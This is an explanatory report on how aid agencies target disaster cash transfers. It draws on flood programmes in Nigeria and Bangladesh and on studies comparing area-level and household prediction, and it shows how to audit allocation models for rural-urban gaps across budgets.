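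In Kogi, Nigeria, GiveDirectly chose six of 41 wards in 2024 based on recent flooding, high poverty and presence in the national social registry, so a flood-prone ward outside the registry could not qualify. All 53 communities in the six wards later flooded. This is good evidence that few payments went to places that stayed dry, but it does not show how many flooded communities the programme left out.

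About 38,000 people registered by phone, of whom 18,000 said they lived in the chosen wards. The call centre reached 15,000 of those and verified around 5,000. Staff then went in person to check those 5,000 and the 3,000 the call centre had failed to reach, and confirmed 4,600 in total. Some residents had to climb trees or roofs to get a signal, so the visits were a valuable safeguard. GiveDirectly does not report how many of the 3,000 qualified, so it is unclear how many eligible people a phone-only check would have missed.

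The Kogi payments began when forecasts showed that 20% of a community area would flood, and GiveDirectly did not check each recipient's income. People who had moved to higher ground before the programme could lose property in the flood and get no payment. Recipients' weekly income more than doubled afterwards, but GiveDirectly reports no comparison group, so part of the increase may be recovery that would have happened without the payments.

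Flash floods leave less time to send aid. On 28 April 2026, water levels in Moulvibazar, in north-eastern Bangladesh, reached the threshold for early aid when crop fields were already under water, according to WFP (2026). The agency sent its first payments the following evening, before the expected peak, and by 30 April more than 20,000 households had received cash. The money could still buy food or help protect a home, but it came too late to save the submerged crops.

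Even with forecasts, agencies still have to choose which places to help. According to Financial Protection Forum's *Ready before the river rises*, existing aid along the Jamuna covers only a fraction of what communities need.

### When prediction is worth its cost

By paying people across a flooded area in Kogi, GiveDirectly avoids the cost of estimating each household's need. Shirali and colleagues study when a fixed budget is better spent on helping the areas with the lowest welfare than on predicting each person's welfare and helping the worst-off.

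In the simplest version of their model, everyone in a chosen area gets aid. If areas are of equal size and differ evenly around an average, the share of aid that reaches people who need it is about

1 − *r* + *g* × *r* × (1 − *b*)

Here *r* is the average share of people who do not need aid, *g* measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much areas differ, and *b* is the budget as a share of the cost of helping everyone.

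Suppose half of the households in a flooded region need help and the agency can afford to help a quarter of all households. Predicting each household's need would cost 20% of the budget. Even if every prediction were correct, only 80% of the money would reach households in need.

| Share in need, from least to worst affected village | Aid reaching need if the agency covers whole villages | Aid reaching need with perfect but costly prediction |
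|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 57.5% | 80% |
| 10% to 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 0% to 100% | 87.5% | 80% |

Household prediction is clearly better in the first case, where need is similar everywhere, and covering whole villages is better in the last. A smaller budget also favours covering whole villages. In the second case, with enough money for only a tenth of households, covering the worst villages would raise the share from 80% to 86%.

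Shirali and colleagues found the same pattern using household incomes in school districts. Helping whole districts did more good than using individual predictions in a sample from the Los Angeles area, where districts were very unequal, but less good in Utah, where districts were more alike.

*Who Pays the RENT?* (Mashiat, Fowler and Das, 2025) challenges two of the assumptions behind these results. The model ignores the cost of travel between places, and it usually assumes that local administrators can avoid helping the best-off people in their area, which is itself a form of targeting. The paper instead uses court records from St. Louis to model outreach workers visiting homes at risk of eviction. Even in that highly segregated city, visiting only high-risk homes reached considerably more of them than visiting every home in the worst neighbourhoods.

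The difference between the two studies probably depends partly on how common need is. Few households face eviction at any one time, so most visits in an untargeted neighbourhood achieve little. After a flood that ruins most homes in a village, few payments would be wasted. Whole-village aid therefore seems well suited to small, badly hit settlements, but it would miss a family with a ruined home in a mostly intact town. It still requires accurate averages for each village, which the agency cannot take from a relief record that undercounts remote places.

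### Better predictions or more capacity?

An agency that already has a model must decide whether to improve it or spend the money on reaching more people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues measure a programme's value as the share of the worst-off people whom it selects:

value = worst-off people selected ÷ all worst-off people

They tested this with records of 274,515 German jobseekers, using a model that explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. Screening the 10% of people with the highest predicted risk found 28% of those who became long-term unemployed, and screening the top 25% found 56%. To find three-quarters of the worst-off, the employment service had to screen a share of the population about 25 percentage points larger than the worst-off group itself.

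The researchers then compared a small increase in screening capacity with an equal increase in the model's R². Under their mathematical assumptions, the increase in capacity finds at least as many people as the increase in R² when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and capacity is no larger than the worst-off group. The choice also depends on cost. If a point of capacity finds twice as many people as a point of R², it is better value if it costs less than twice as much.

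They also found that a decision tree small enough to print on one page lost only 1% to 8% of the full model's value. A relief agency might accept that loss to get a ranking that officials could explain to villagers.

These results apply more directly to sending surveyors than to sending cash. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that screening someone not in need does no harm, but a grant to such a household uses up money that another family needed. An agency could use a rough model to decide where to survey, then use the results to decide whom to pay.

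### An audit of who gets selected

Aiken and colleagues recommend auditing every satellite poverty map for bias before use, and the same precaution makes sense for other allocation models. An auditor should first identify what the model predicts and compare it with the purpose of the aid. If the model predicts damage in dollars but the programme exists to rehouse families, the auditor needs to count families without a habitable home.

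The next step is an independent survey of need in rural and urban areas. Surveyors should choose households at random and ask the same questions in both areas, without using the model's ranking or past aid records. The sample must include people who never applied and hard-to-reach villages. The auditor then checks which households in need the model would have selected.

| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
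| Households surveyed | 400 | 400 |
| Households in need | 120 | 160 |
| Of those, selected | 84 | 80 |
| Share of households in need selected | 70% | 50% |

The model gives a rural household in need a 50% chance of selection, compared with 70% for an urban one. This gap of 20 percentage points violates equal chance given need. The model would still appear fair in a simple count, because it selects almost the same number of households in need in each group.

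Because this is a sample, the true gap may be larger or smaller. If the households are independent of each other, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 120 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 160) = 0.113

The true gap is therefore likely to be between about 9 and 31 points, and chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The result is much less certain if the model selects whole villages and neighbourhoods. Everyone in a village then gets the same decision, so interviewing more households there adds almost no information about the model. Suppose the survey covers 20 urban and 20 rural places, all with the same number of households in need, and the model selects 14 of the urban places and 10 of the rural ones. The gap is still 20 points, but its interval runs from about −10 to 50. An auditor checking a ranking of villages should therefore visit many villages and interview a few households in each.

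The auditor should also compare the model with the procedure it would replace. If officials currently select 65% of urban households in need and 35% of rural ones, the model would help more people in both groups and narrow the gap from 30 points to 20. Rejecting the model because its selection rates are still unequal would leave both groups worse off.

### Signed errors and the real budget

To find out why the model selects fewer rural households, the auditor should look at signed errors (predicted need minus measured need). If the model predicts an average of 34 ruined homes in villages that average 40, the average error is −6. If it predicts an average of 31 in urban neighbourhoods that average 30, the error there is +1. In that case, the model is moving aid towards urban areas.

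The direction of the average error can be misleading. In Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States, Aiken and colleagues found that the satellite model overestimated rural wealth on average but still ranked rural areas as too poor relative to urban ones. An agency that uses a ranking should therefore compare each place's predicted rank with its survey rank, as well as checking the size of the errors.

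The final test should use the budget that the agency expects to have. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) examines programmes that serve priority categories in order until the money runs out. When the money runs out within a category, one more grant raises a group's chance of aid by

(1 ÷ size of group) × (group's share of the category at the cut-off)

Suppose 200 urban and 200 rural households are in need. The model puts 100 urban and 20 rural households in the top category, 40 urban and 120 rural in the second, and 60 of each in the third. The agency chooses households at random within each category.

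| Grants available | Urban households in need helped | Rural households in need helped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| 200 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 280 | 70% | 70% | 0 |

An audit with a budget of 280 grants would find no disparity. If the budget then fell to 120 grants, the same model would leave rural households only a fifth as likely as urban ones to receive aid. Relief budgets are often uncertain, so the auditor should test a range of plausible budgets and report the gap for each.

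### Who has called for such checks

Researchers and public auditors have recommended tests of this kind. GAO did so for FEMA's risk index, without success. *Rural Proofing Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, urges Kansas to require *rural proofing* before state agencies adopt or expand high-impact AI tools. This means checking whether a system takes account of rural conditions, such as long distances, limited services and small datasets. The proposal would also require any state AI task force to consider rural conditions, have agencies consult residents through trusted local organisations, teach residents and public workers about AI, and publish the Kansas approach for other states to copy.

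The proposal concerns health and social services, but the same requirement could cover disaster aid. Checking a model before adoption is sensible because the agency can reject or change it before anyone depends on it. For an allocation model, Kansas would also need to define what counts as failing the check, for example by setting the largest acceptable gap between the chances that rural and urban households in need receive aid.
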